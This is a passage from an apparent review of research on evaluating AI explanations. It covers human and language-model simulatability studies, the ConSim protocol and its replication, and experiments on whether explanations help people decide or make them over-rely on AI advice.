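Finally, some explanations led people to change a correct prediction to a wrong one by including a persuasive detail that didn't determine the model's answer. For example, one volunteer read a comparison between mail carriers and more dangerous jobs and concluded that the model would call police work dangerous.

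### Is a gain of two points a gain?

Hong and Roth conclude that explanations improve people's ability to anticipate the model, and that their human study shows "measurable accuracy gains". The numbers are too small to support this. There were about 700 predictions in each phase, and the table's rows add up to 430 correct predictions without explanations and 445 with them, a difference of 15. (The rows therefore average 63.6% in the second phase, slightly more than the 63.4% that Hong and Roth report.)

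The standard error of a difference is roughly how far it would typically vary by chance if someone repeated the study. Treating all the predictions as independent, it is

√(0.614 × 0.386 / 700 + 0.634 × 0.366 / 700) ≈ 0.026

or 2.6 points, which is more than the gain of 2.0 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 3 points to a gain of about 7. The separate rows are even less certain. The largest gain, 6 points for contextualization, is about the size of its own standard error, so the study can't show which kinds of question benefit most from explanations.

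The predictions were not independent, because the same people judged the same items in both phases. A paired analysis would count how many predictions went from wrong to right and how many from right to wrong. A difference of 15 would pass the usual 5% threshold if 36 predictions had improved and 21 had got worse, but would fall far short of it if 100 had improved and 85 had got worse. Hong and Roth give only the totals. Each volunteer also made many predictions, and one person's predictions tend to resemble each other, which would usually make the result less certain.

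Another problem is that everyone saw the explanations in the second phase, so some of the increase in accuracy and confidence may come from having already thought about the questions. A control group that saw the questions twice without explanations would show how much.

The study makes a large benefit unlikely, at least for these students and GPT-4, a model from 2023. A gain of 10 points would be well outside the interval. But an experimenter would need roughly 9,000 independent predictions in each phase to reliably detect a true gain of 2 points. Hong and Roth acknowledge that their sample gives them limited power to detect small effects.

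The rise in confidence is much larger. With explanations, people's average confidence was between "confident" and "very confident", but more than a third of their predictions were wrong. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) describes a similar result in a decision task, where explanations raised people's confidence but made them no more accurate than seeing the AI's prediction alone. We would expect this from the illusion of explanatory depth.

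### Larger gains with a language model as predictor

Studies with people are hard to scale, as *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) notes, so many researchers now use a language model to make the predictions. Studies that do this tend to find larger gains than studies with people. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026), self-explanations raised the accuracy of these model predictors by 3.8 to 10.8 points, and the best explanations corrected about a third of the predictors' errors. In Hong and Roth's human study, the net gain was 15 predictions, equivalent to correcting about one error in eighteen.

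In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (June 2026) compared self-explanations with attributions put into words, using a language model, GPT-5-mini, instead of people to make predictions. Three small open models answered questions about Wikipedia passages, and GPT-5-mini predicted each model's answer to a second question about the same passage. The study used 1,204 pairs of questions and counted a prediction as correct only if it matched the model's answer exactly, apart from minor differences in form.

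| Explanation of the first answer | Gain across the three models (points) |
|---|---|
| Reasoning written before answering | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Most influential sentence of the passage, quoted | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Most influential sentence and word | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after answering | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Influential features reworded fluently by a language model | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

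The form of an explanation affected how much it helped this predictor. A single word, such as "Arthur" for a question about who patented an engine, was useless, but the sentence containing it helped considerably. Making the attribution more fluent removed most of the benefit.

It is less clear that the gains came from learning about the model. Hong and Roth describe prompts that gave GPT-5-mini the two questions and the first answer, but not the passage. Any sentence from the passage could therefore help it answer the second question, even if the sentence revealed nothing about the model. Hong and Roth's own checks suggest this happened to some extent. For Llama 3, one of the models, a random sentence gave a gain of about 4 points, compared with 17 for the most influential sentence. When they gave GPT-5-mini Llama's reasoning and had it predict the other two models, the gain still averaged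 18 points, compared with 24 for predicting Llama itself. About three quarters of that gain therefore seems to come from information about the task, which would help in predicting any competent model.

### Explaining how a model identifies birds

*Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, November 2026) describes a pilot study with human participants. Tomczyk and colleagues built a model that identifies a bird's species from a photograph. It divides the bird into parts and calculates the evidence from each part, or pair of parts, using only the pixels in them. The explanation shows how much each part contributed, next to an example bird of the predicted species. The researchers compared this explanation with those from three other methods. ProtoViT also matches parts of the photo to example birds, while Grad-CAM and PDiscoFormer use heat maps to show which areas mattered.

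Thirty-three participants each saw three photos per method. Each photo came with four explanations, each giving the evidence for a different possible species, and participants picked the one they thought belonged to the true species. Guessing would match the model's own prediction 25% of the time. Participants' choices matched it 51.5% of the time with the new method, 46.5% with ProtoViT, 38.4% with Grad-CAM and 33.3% with PDiscoFormer.

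Tomczyk and colleagues suggest that faithful explanations make a model's decisions easier to anticipate, but their study is weak evidence for this. It had no condition without explanations, so it can't show how much they improved prediction, and participants were trying to identify the bird rather than predict the model. Each method had only 99 trials, and the lead over ProtoViT, 51 matches to 46, could easily be due to chance. The two methods with the highest rates also show pictures of example birds, which participants could have compared with the photo. In a second task, people judged from one explanation whether the model was right. Grad-CAM did best at 64.6%, compared with 53.4% for the new method and 50% expected from guessing.

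The new method was far more faithful than the others by the researchers' main measure. The importance it gave each part had a correlation of 0.94 with the effect of removing that part, compared with 0.11 for ProtoViT and 0.34 for PDiscoFormer. But faithfulness alone does not seem to determine how well people can predict a model, because the new method's lead in prediction was much smaller than these scores would suggest, and PDiscoFormer came last despite scoring higher than ProtoViT.

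Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, tested this link more directly. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes. Highlighting marked the part of each graph that supposedly decided its class. The task was artificial, so nobody could rely on prior knowledge. The highlighting was fully correct for some participants, and for others it overlapped the correct part by 85%, 70% or 55%. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the class of 20 more.

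Participants predicted less accurately when the highlighting was 70% or 55% correct than when it was fully correct, but they did no worse at 55% than at 70%. The comparison between 85% and 100% was inconclusive. Even with fully correct highlighting, only some participants predicted well above chance. Faithfulness therefore helps, but small improvements may make no difference, and many people don't benefit even from a perfect attribution.

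### Prediction without understanding, and understanding without prediction

Subtracting people's accuracy without an explanation controls for what they already knew, but not for general knowledge they pick up from the explanation. Someone who reads that people in Morocco rarely eat pork can answer more questions about Moroccan food, and will then better predict any well-informed model's answers. Hong and Roth's exchange of reasoning between models offers a way to control for this. An experimenter could give one group the model's own explanation and another group a different model's explanation of the same answer. The difference in accuracy between the groups would show what people had learned about this model in particular.

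People can also predict a model's decisions accurately while being wrong about how it works. Some of Baer and colleagues' participants did this, describing the wrong pattern when asked what the AI had used. Their rule presumably matched the real one on most of the test graphs but could fail on others. Reasoning text carries a similar risk. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (2025), researchers removed earlier steps from a model's reasoning one at a time to find out which later steps depended on them, and the results did not match what people inferred from reading the text. The large gains from such text in the June study therefore don't show that a human reader would understand how the model reached its answer.

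A low gain can also have causes other than a poor explanation. Someone who already knows the model well will gain little from even a good explanation. People may also understand an explanation but forget it before they are tested. Hase and Bansal did not let students look back at the explained examples during the forward test, and some students said they found it hard to remember what they had learned.

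Some models are hard to predict even for people who understand them. A programmer who writes a chess program stronger than herself can know exactly how it chooses its moves, but she can't predict them all, or she would play as well as it does. Language models are also subject to chance. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that the same model can give different outputs to the same input. If a model answers yes to a question in seven runs out of ten, someone who knows this can do no better than predict yes every time and be wrong in three of them. It would be fairer to ask participants how often such a model will answer yes, and to compare their estimates with its answers over many runs.

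## Can a language model stand in for the human reader?

Hase and Bansal collected 2,166 responses from 32 students. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected about 490,000 predictions for roughly $7 by giving the test to a language model, GPT-4o-mini, instead of people. Researchers call this method automated simulatability, and they call the model that makes the predictions the simulator.

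There are reasons besides cost to use a language model in place of human readers. Bombassei De Bona, Dominici and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Explanations Through LLMs*, point out that doctors and other experts have little time for studies, and that small groups of participants give inconsistent results. Someone who has studied one explanation of a model also can't judge a second without being influenced by the first. Each new comparison therefore needs new participants, whereas the same language model can be reused because it starts afresh with every prompt.

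### The ConSim protocol

ConSim tests concept explanations of text classifiers. One of these classifiers assigns a short biography to one of ten professions. To explain it, researchers look for directions in its activations that may stand for concepts, and describe each direction by the five words that activate it most. In an example from Poché and colleagues, one concept is "dentistry, dentist, dental, tooth, teeth" and another is "patel, bangalore, delhi, nagar, india". Both count towards the answer "dentist". Readers would expect this of the dental words, but they would need the explanation to learn that Indian names and places have the same effect in this classifier.

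The test has three phases:

1. In the initial phase, the simulator receives a description of the task, the list of professions and a general explanation of which concepts matter for each profession.
2. In the learning phase, it receives 20 biographies with the classifier's answers. Some prompts also list the concepts that contributed to each answer.
3. In the evaluation phase, it predicts the classifier's answers for 20 new biographies. It gets no explanations of these, because they would give the answers away.

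The score is the share of correct predictions. Prompts without the explanations provide a baseline. Like Hase and Bansal, Poché and colleagues chose texts so that the classifier labeled half of them correctly and half incorrectly.

GPT-4o-mini could classify the texts almost as well as the classifiers, so it might not have needed the explanations. Poché and colleagues therefore hid the class names in some prompts, replacing "surgeon" with "Class_0". The explanations clearly helped when the names were hidden, but brought no detectable improvement when the real names were shown.

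Poché and colleagues used the scores to rank five methods of finding concepts. Non-negative matrix factorisation, which builds the activations from parts that can only be added together, came first. Two standard statistical methods, PCA and SVD, did worse than no explanation. Two of Google's Gemini models produced similar rankings when they replaced GPT-4o-mini. Poché and colleagues acknowledged they had no proof that people would produce the same ranking.

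### Three kinds of explanation, four simulators

In September 2026, Poché and a largely new team published a replication, *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*. They used six collections of texts, including biographies, film reviews and news, and drew 50 random samples from each to make the scores more stable. The concept methods ranked in broadly the same order as before, with PCA and SVD again near the bottom.

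The team then added two other kinds of explanation, attributions and rationales. They used LIME for the attributions. Rationales are justifications in ordinary prose, and since the classifiers can't write, a small language model wrote one for each of their answers. Four language models served as simulators, and the table compares their scores with and without explanations. Three prompts contained concepts.

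| Simulator | Concepts | Attributions | Rationales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3.5-9B | Better with all three prompts | Better | No clear difference |
| Gemma-4-12B | Better with two of three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Phi-4 | Better with all three | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Worse with two of three | Worse | Worse |

Even the improvements were small. The first three simulators averaged between 64% and 68%, and concepts generally added only one to three points. The result for rationales is weak evidence about self-explanations, since the model that wrote the rationales had no access to the classifier's workings.

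Llama was the weakest of the four simulators, and the team suggests that its results may reflect the model's own limitations. But a researcher who had used only Llama would have concluded that explanations do harm. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* averages its results over a pool of predictor models, which makes them less dependent on any one model but can hide such disagreements.

### Solving the task instead of predicting the model

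One of the baseline prompts contained only the task description and the class names. Without any explanations or examples of the classifier's answers, the simulator still scored above 0.7 on several collections of texts.

Suppose the classifier is right about 50 of 100 texts. A simulator that always gives the true answer will match the classifier on only those 50, for a score of 0.5. A score of 0.7 requires 70 matches. At most 50 of these can come from texts that the classifier got right, so at least 20 must come from the 50 that it got wrong. The simulator has therefore reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's errors without any information about the classifier.

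This is probably because the same texts mislead both models. If a surgeon's biography mentions only a hospital and a medical school, many readers would guess "physician". Balancing the sample limits the score of a simulator that always gives the correct label, but a simulator that makes the same mistakes as the classifier can still score well.

The team's hypothesis is that simulators mostly solve the classification task themselves, and that explanations change their answers only slightly. Several other results fit this:

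- Predictions from different prompts, with and without explanations, agreed with each other 77% to 90% of the time.
- On one collection of film reviews, the simulators gave the true verdict more than 90% of the time when they had no examples to learn from. They matched the classifier only about half the time, as a simulator that ignored it would.
- For one set of medical biographies, SVD's main concept for "dentist" was a list of academic words that counted against it, while a rival method listed dentistry and teeth in its favour. Both methods averaged 0.712.
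- Telling the simulator to reproduce the classifier's answer, even if it disagreed, generally lowered the score.

The explanations may have contained little useful information, so these results don't prove that the simulators ignored them. The clearest gains came on texts expressing emotions that are hard to tell apart, such as anger and annoyance, where a simulator has more trouble solving the task alone.

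If a simulator can solve the task on its own, an explanation can look less useful than it would be to a person who knows less. In Hong and Roth's June study, the simulator couldn't see the passage, so the explanations probably looked more useful than they would be to a person. How much a simulator gains from an explanation therefore depends heavily on what it already knows, which may be very different from what the intended audience knows.

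### Giving away the hidden names

Hiding the class names forces the simulator to use the explanations, as intended, but the simulator can use them to recover the names. If the important words for Class_0 are "surgery" and "surgeons", the simulator can infer that Class_0 means surgeon and go back to solving the task on its own.

To show how much this matters, the replication team invented an explanation that reveals only the class names. Its one concept for each class is the name of that class, so the explanation of Class_0 is "surgeon". This is useless for understanding how the classifier works. When the real names were visible, it improved the score by only 0.002 over no explanation, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the names were hidden, its average score was 0.138 higher than with no explanation and 0.022 higher than with the best real method.

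These figures imply that the best real method gained about 0.116 over no explanation when the names were hidden. Revealing the names alone can produce a gain of that size, so the gain isn't evidence that the method conveyed anything about the classifier. The same doubt applies to the gains with hidden names in the original ConSim study. A method could rank highly because its word lists make each profession easy to recognise, while a discovery such as the link between Indian names and dentists adds little to its score. Removing the class names from the explanations wouldn't solve the problem, because words like "tooth" and "dental" identify a dentist just as well.

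*Limitations of Automated Simulatability* recommends five changes:

- Include more of the classifier's errors. If it is wrong about 80% of the texts, a simulator that always gives the true answer will score only 0.2.
- Add a baseline that only reveals the names, and distrust any method that can't beat it.
- Use several simulators, prefer the more capable ones, and report their results separately.
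- Repeat the test on enough samples, and report the size of each gain as well as its statistical significance.
- Choose new or difficult tasks that the simulator can't easily solve from what it learned in training.

The team tested only simulators with up to 15 billion parameters and without step-by-step reasoning. Larger models may be better at following the instruction to imitate a classifier, but they are also better at solving the task. The recommendations would make it harder for a simulator to score well without learning about the classifier, but only a comparison with people can show whether it responds to explanations as they do.

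### Do simulators predict what people predict?

In their January study, Hong and Roth gave a language model the same yes/no questions as their volunteers. The model made the same prediction as the volunteers 60.1% of the time without explanations and 59.1% with them.

This is much less agreement than it sounds. Someone who tossed a coin would agree with the volunteers half the time. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement, corrects for this:

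kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If chance agreement is 50%, kappa is (0.60 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.2, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa could be lower, because chance agreement rises if both the volunteers and the model favored the same answer. If each said yes 70% of the time, chance agreement would be 58% and kappa only about 0.05.

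The 60% figures match the average for GPT-3.5 Turbo, the weaker of two simulators. The stronger one, GPT-4.1, did no better, averaging about 57% in both phases. GPT-3.5 Turbo agreed with people on about 80% of questions with added facts, but on only about a third of those that changed a condition behind the original question, where it usually predicted the opposite of what people predicted.

The two groups also took slightly different tests. The volunteers had to guess, but the simulators could decline to answer, which Hong and Roth counted as wrong. In one typical comparison, explanations raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 36% to 66%. Much of this gain came from its answering more of the questions, 77% instead of 46%. Among the questions it answered, accuracy rose only from 80% to 86%.

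The results don't show how often the volunteers agreed with each other, which is an important omission. If two people agree only 60% of the time, we can't expect a simulator to agree with them much more often. Chen and colleagues (2023) did measure agreement between people, and found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other. But their participants judged what answer an explanation implied, which is closer to reading comprehension than to predicting a model's behaviour. Despite GPT-4's result, Chen and colleagues kept human judges for the set of questions that Hong and Roth later used. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) takes the same sensible step of comparing agreement between people with agreement between people and a model before automating the judgments.

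A language model standing in for people might answer individual questions differently and still lead to the same overall conclusions. Bombassei De Bona and colleagues tested this by repeating an earlier human experiment, using seven language models as participants. The human participants had seen explanations from an app that assessed whether someone was over the drink-drive limit or whether a chemical was safe. They rated how helpful the explanations were, predicted the app's decisions in new cases, and rated their confidence. The best language models reproduced six of the experiment's nine statistical results. They did best on predictions and worst on confidence.

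ConSim cites this study as evidence that simulators can approximate people, but the evidence is weak. The best of the seven models matched six results, and coin tosses would match six or more about a quarter of the time if each result could only match or not match. The original experiment may also have been in the models' training data, as Bombassei De Bona and colleagues note.

### What simulators are good for

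Simulators are inexpensive, can be used at scale and produce stable rankings. The stability is a weaker argument for using them, because simulators can agree with each other for the wrong reasons. Qwen, Gemma and Phi-4 made the same prediction about 85% of the time in the replication, but if all three solve the task themselves, their agreement is not evidence about human readers.

Some researchers replace the reader with a network that learns from explanations during training. In *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*, Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) fed attributions from one translation model into a smaller one and measured how much its translations improved. The attributions that helped most tended to be those that another network of the same type could most easily learn to reproduce. However, explanations that help such a network may not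 help a person. Results can also depend on which model replaces the reader. In their June study, Hong and Roth found that a trained network and GPT-5-mini gave similar results for step-by-step reasoning, but not for attributions.

The evidence best supports using simulators to prepare studies with people. A simulator that receives no explanations can identify questions answerable from general knowledge, so researchers can replace them before recruiting anyone. Simulators can also help developers choose which of many explanations to test first. *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation* (2026) investigates using language models at this stage, while developers are still revising their explanations. The evidence doesn't support using simulators to estimate how much an explanation will help people or how confident it will make them.

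Lucie's bank could try its question about a clean payment record on several language models before recruiting volunteers. If the models gave the wrong answer, 595, the bank could rewrite the letter at once. If they answered that the letter doesn't contain enough information, the bank would still need the volunteers, because that answer may depend on knowledge of Shapley values that few loan applicants have.

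## Do explanations help people make better decisions?

A loan officer at Lucie's bank needs to know when to overrule SmartCredit's score. She doesn't need to predict it, because it is on her screen. To test whether explanations help people judge when to overrule an AI system, researchers ask people to make decisions with the system's advice, and compare those who also see explanations with those who don't. There are few such experiments, and their results have mostly been disappointing.

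### How often researchers test explanations on people

For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and found 18,254 papers whose title or abstract mentioned explainable or interpretable AI. They narrowed these to 253 that also contained a phrase such as "user evaluation", "human experiment" or "end-user feedback". They read the 253 and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original 18,254, included any kind of human study.

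This method misses many relevant papers. The second search didn't include common terms such as "user study" or "participants". The titles and abstracts of three of the best-known experiments in the field, described below, contain none of the required phrases, so the search would have missed them. It also left out workshop papers and papers not in English. Suh and colleagues reply that even if the true share were ten times their estimate, it would be only 7%. It could be higher still, since they cite a review of 300 papers from leading AI conferences in which one in five tested explanations with users. By either estimate, most papers that propose explanations don't test them with users.

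A human study may also reveal little. Many of the 128 papers only asked people whether they found the method explainable, some relied on two or three experts, and 13 didn't report how many people took part. Experiments that measure people's decisions are rarer. Haag (2026) sought to combine their results in a meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. Of the first 221 articles Haag read in full, 83 didn't measure how well people performed a task. After following up citations and excluding unsuitable designs, Haag could use 27 articles.

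### Predicting the AI and deciding with its help

Researchers often use a proxy task, a simpler task that stands in for the real one. A popular choice is predicting the model's output. In *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020) tested whether results from this proxy carry over to decisions. They used 24 photos of meals and asked participants whether fat made up more than a certain share of the nutrients. A simulated AI answered for each meal and was wrong about a quarter of them. It explained its answers either with photos of four meals it treated as similar or with a list of the main ingredients it had recognised.

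In one experiment, 183 people saw the true fat content and the AI's explanation, then predicted the AI's answer. In the other, 102 people judged the fat content themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answers with explanations, 19 saw the answers alone, and 18 had no help.

| Task and measure | Photos of similar meals | List of ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the AI: accuracy | 64% | 64% |
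| Predicting the AI: trust in it, from 1 to 5 | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Deciding: trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: accuracy when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

Accuracy on the prediction test did not differ between the two kinds of explanation. But when people made their own decisions, the photos helped them catch many more of the AI's errors. Once, the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce, and anyone who compared the pictures could see the mismatch. Yet people trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, so their trust did not indicate which explanation helped them more.

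Buçinca and colleagues think the two tasks demand different amounts of attention. People have to study an explanation to predict the AI's answer from it, but when judging a meal they can ignore the explanation and accept the advice. A small follow-up supports this: eleven people made the same decisions while thinking aloud, and eight of them preferred the photos, as most people had in the prediction test. Having to talk about the explanations may have made them pay attention.

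Explanations raised overall accuracy in this study from 68% with the AI's answers alone to 74%. People without help were right 46% of the time. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so people could have done just as well by copying all of its answers.

### A clear formula and an odd apartment

If people easily ignore explanations of complex models, a model simple enough to read might help them more. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested this in four experiments with 3,800 people, who estimated the prices of New York apartments with a model's help. Some participants saw the model's formula, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot. Others saw the same predictions without the formula. The model used two facts about each apartment for some participants and eight for others.

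In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-factor formula were best at predicting the model's output. But their own price estimates were no closer to the model's than those of people who saw the eight-factor model without its formula. Following the model more closely would have helped on ordinary apartments, where it was more accurate than the people using it.

The last apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $700,000 for the two extra bathrooms, which made the price far too high. Participants who could see the formula had the information they needed to spot the problem, but they corrected the price less than those who couldn't see it. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices closer to the US average, gave the same result.

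Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's numbers distracted people from the apartment itself. In the fourth experiment, about half of the 800 participants saw a note pointing out the unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the formula again made people worse at correcting the model if they didn't see the note, but made no significant difference if they did. The note was randomly assigned, so this is good evidence that it counteracted the harm, though it doesn't prove that distraction was the cause. The participants were lay people using one simple model, and an estate agent might have noticed the unusual combination without the note.

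### Accepting good and bad advice alike

Several earlier studies had found that explanations made decisions more accurate. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) pointed out in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* that the AI in these studies was usually much more accurate than the people. In one study, people identified fake hotel reviews 51% of the time alone and 75% with the AI's help, but the AI alone reached 87%, so leaving the decision to the AI would have been the most accurate option. Anything that makes people agree with such an AI more often will raise their accuracy, whether or not they understand it.

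Bansal and colleagues therefore chose questions on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Some worked alone, some saw the AI's answer and its confidence, and others also saw an explanation. The explanations highlighted influential words in the reviews or gave an argument for an answer to the logic question. Participants learned after each question whether they were right, and could earn a bonus for beating the AI.

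People who saw the AI's answer and confidence were more accurate than people or the AI alone. For beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, the AI 84%, and the two together 89%. Adding explanations didn't significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks, and with standard explanations the beer review score was 88%. Even highlights chosen by one of the researchers, which participants rated as more useful, didn't do so.

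For beer reviews and logic questions, explanations of the AI's answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects can cancel out in the overall figures. If explanations persuade people to accept two more correct answers about beer reviews and two more wrong ones, their accuracy stays the same. An experimenter who measured only overall accuracy would conclude that the explanations had no effect and miss the increase in overreliance.

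The explanations may also have contained little that people could use. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) estimates how well an ideal decision-maker could do by combining people's own judgements with the explanations they saw. In a sentiment task like Bansal and colleagues', even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little, because the explanations added almost nothing to what people already knew. But in a study of deceptive texts, which people find much harder to judge, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved decisions.

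### The evidence in 2026

Haag's meta-analysis gives the best estimate of the average effect on accuracy. It covers 33 studies in which people chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan, and measures effects with Hedges' g:

g = (average accuracy with explanations − average accuracy without) / standard deviation

The full calculation includes a slight correction for small samples. The standard deviation measures how much accuracy varies from person to person.

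AI advice with explanations improved people's decisions by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help (95% confidence interval 0.28 to 0.76), and by 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations (0.01 to 0.16). Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from the advice. In Bansal and colleagues' beer task, where the standard deviation was 5 or 6 percentage points, an effect of 0.09 would be about half a percentage point.

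Even this may be too high. Haag rated each study's risk of bias, for example from selective reporting or a poorly described method of assigning people to groups. Adding explanations had an effect of 0.28 in studies with a high risk of bias and 0.05 (not statistically significant) in those with a low risk. Attributions had an effect of 0.11, examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, but these differences could easily be due to chance, so the data don't support preferring one kind of explanation for all decisions.

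Accuracy is only one of the outcomes that matter, and the evidence on the others is less complete:

- **Trust.** Explanations can raise it without a matching gain in accuracy. In Buçinca and colleagues' decision experiment, trust rose from 3.17 to 3.56 out of 5. The 2026 study of calibrated reliance mentioned earlier found a similar pattern for people's confidence.
- **Overreliance.** Haag didn't measure it, so the small average effect on accuracy could conceal larger changes in how people respond to right and wrong advice.
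- **Speed.** Haag didn't measure this either. An explanation that leaves accuracy unchanged would still be worth having if it let a doctor decide in half the time, and a nuisance if it doubled the time.

Another limitation, as *Cognitive Decision Intelligence Framework for Explainable AI Systems* points out, is that studies of decision quality often test members of the public, while many real decisions require expertise. A radiologist may be better than an online volunteer at seeing that an explanation makes no medical sense, but may also be busier and so less likely to read it.

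Explanations written by language models have a similar effect on reliance. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a preregistered experiment in which 308 people answered factual questions with a language model's help. The model's explanations, which were supporting details of the kind chatbots routinely give, made people rely more on both correct and incorrect answers. People relied less on incorrect answers when the model also gave sources, or when its explanation contained inconsistencies.

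### Why people rely too much, and what might help

One proposed mechanism is that people take explanations as "a general signal of competence" instead of evaluating each one's content. This was the conclusion of an earlier experiment quoted in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026). A patient might similarly trust a doctor who gives reasons without being able to judge the reasons.

The mere presence of an explanation can account for only part of its effect on people, because Kim and colleagues found that inconsistencies in the explanation also made a difference. Nor does it account well for the apartment results, since the formula didn't make people follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments. Distraction explains those results better, and in the meal experiment people may have wanted to avoid the effort of checking. These mechanisms call for different remedies.

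People who form an opinion before seeing the AI's answer have to think when the two disagree. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment by Green and Chen in which people decided most accurately when they had to commit to a preliminary answer before seeing the AI's. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' third experiment, 999 people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and seeing the model's formula no longer made them worse at correcting its mistakes. This evidence is weaker because the experiment also differed from the first two in other ways, such as no longer requiring participants to predict the model's output.

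*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* recommends such forcing functions, including asking users why a recommendation might be wrong, but people may dislike them. In the experiment the paper quotes, people handled the AI's errors best in the conditions they liked and trusted least. A company that chooses its design by customer satisfaction would therefore tend to reject the most effective one.

**Showing uncertainty.** An AI's confidence can be a good guide to its errors. In Bansal and colleagues' review tasks, the AI was wrong about 8 of 50 reviews, and 7 of those were among the 25 on which it was less confident. (The researchers first had to correct the confidence figures, which neural networks often get wrong.) They also tried an adaptive explanation, which highlighted evidence for the opposite answer whenever confidence was low. People then agreed with the AI less in those cases, but their overall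 accuracy didn't significantly improve. Doubting the AI helps only if people can find the right answer themselves, and looking for low confidence wouldn't help them catch the eighth error, which the AI made with high confidence.

**Making errors easy to check.** The mismatched photos of churros and fries made errors easy to check, and a source lets readers compare a chatbot's answer with something outside the model. Book reviews were the exception among Bansal and colleagues' tasks. When the AI was wrong about a book review, explaining its answer raised people's accuracy by 5 points compared with showing only the AI's confidence. Most of these errors were obvious, and Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants became more sceptical after seeing a few.

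That kind of learning depends on finding out who was right. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human--AI synergy* (2025) lists ten studies of human–AI teams that gave participants feedback during the main task, including Bansal and colleagues'. A loan officer, by contrast, may wait years to learn whether a borrower defaults, and she will never learn whether the applicants she refused would have repaid.

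### Which qualities matter for which use

Developers also have to decide what a good explanation should be like, and the answer may depend on what it is for. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (HCOMP 2022), Liao, Zhang and colleagues asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investment experience to rate the importance of twelve qualities of explanations, from 1 to 5, in different contexts of use. Each expert considered one application, such as lending, hiring or medical diagnosis, while the online workers all considered an AI system that gives investment advice.

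The table shows the three highest-rated qualities in each context, with the two groups combined. "Candour" here means that an explanation discloses its limitations, and "uncertainty" means that it conveys how sure the AI is.

| Context of use | Highest-rated qualities |
|---|---|
| Improving a model (experts only) | Faithfulness 4.61, stability 4.27, uncertainty 4.24 |
| Judging what a system can do | Comprehensibility, uncertainty and candour, all 4.24 |
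| Making a decision with its help | Uncertainty 4.31, candour 4.24, faithfulness 4.22 |
| Adjusting how it behaves | Candour 4.46, uncertainty 4.34, faithfulness 4.31 |
| Learning about a subject | Stability 4.27, faithfulness 4.24, comprehensibility 4.19 |
| Auditing a model | Faithfulness 4.66, candour 4.36, completeness 4.28 |

The ratings depended significantly on the context, but experts' ratings did not differ significantly between applications. An auditor of a lending system may therefore need explanations with much the same qualities as an auditor of a hiring system does, but rather different ones from those a loan officer needs. Comprehensibility averaged 4.07 for decisions and 3.60 for audits, presumably because an auditor has time to work through a difficult explanation. Some participants would accept a slightly less faithful explanation that was easier to understand when first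 learning a system.

Experts and users disagreed about some qualities. For making decisions, experts rated the ability to ask follow-up questions highest, at 4.29, while users gave it 3.81. Users cared more than experts about explanations tailored to their needs, rating them 4.28 for judging what a system can do, compared with the experts' 3.63. Neither group thought it very important that an explanation agree with what they already knew. This quality, which is close to plausibility, averaged 3.46 across all contexts, near the bottom of the list.

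Many of the differences in the ratings are too small for a sample of 67 people to establish, and Liao and colleagues warn that people's opinions may not match their behaviour. Buçinca and colleagues' results make this a serious concern, since their participants preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching errors. The ratings are more useful for choosing what to test. For example, if uncertainty matters most for decisions, experimenters should ask people to judge from an explanation whether the AI is likely to be wrong. Liao and colleagues point out that asking people to predict the AI's output doesn't measure this.

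### Understanding an explanation and deciding well

People who understand an AI system better seem to use it better, at least in some settings. In *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), participants who scored higher on a test of how the system used its inputs made better decisions with its help. Those who merely found the explanations useful were more likely to accept both good and bad advice, and the two effects cancelled out. These are correlations, so the participants who made better decisions may have done so because they were more careful or capable in general, not because they understood the system.

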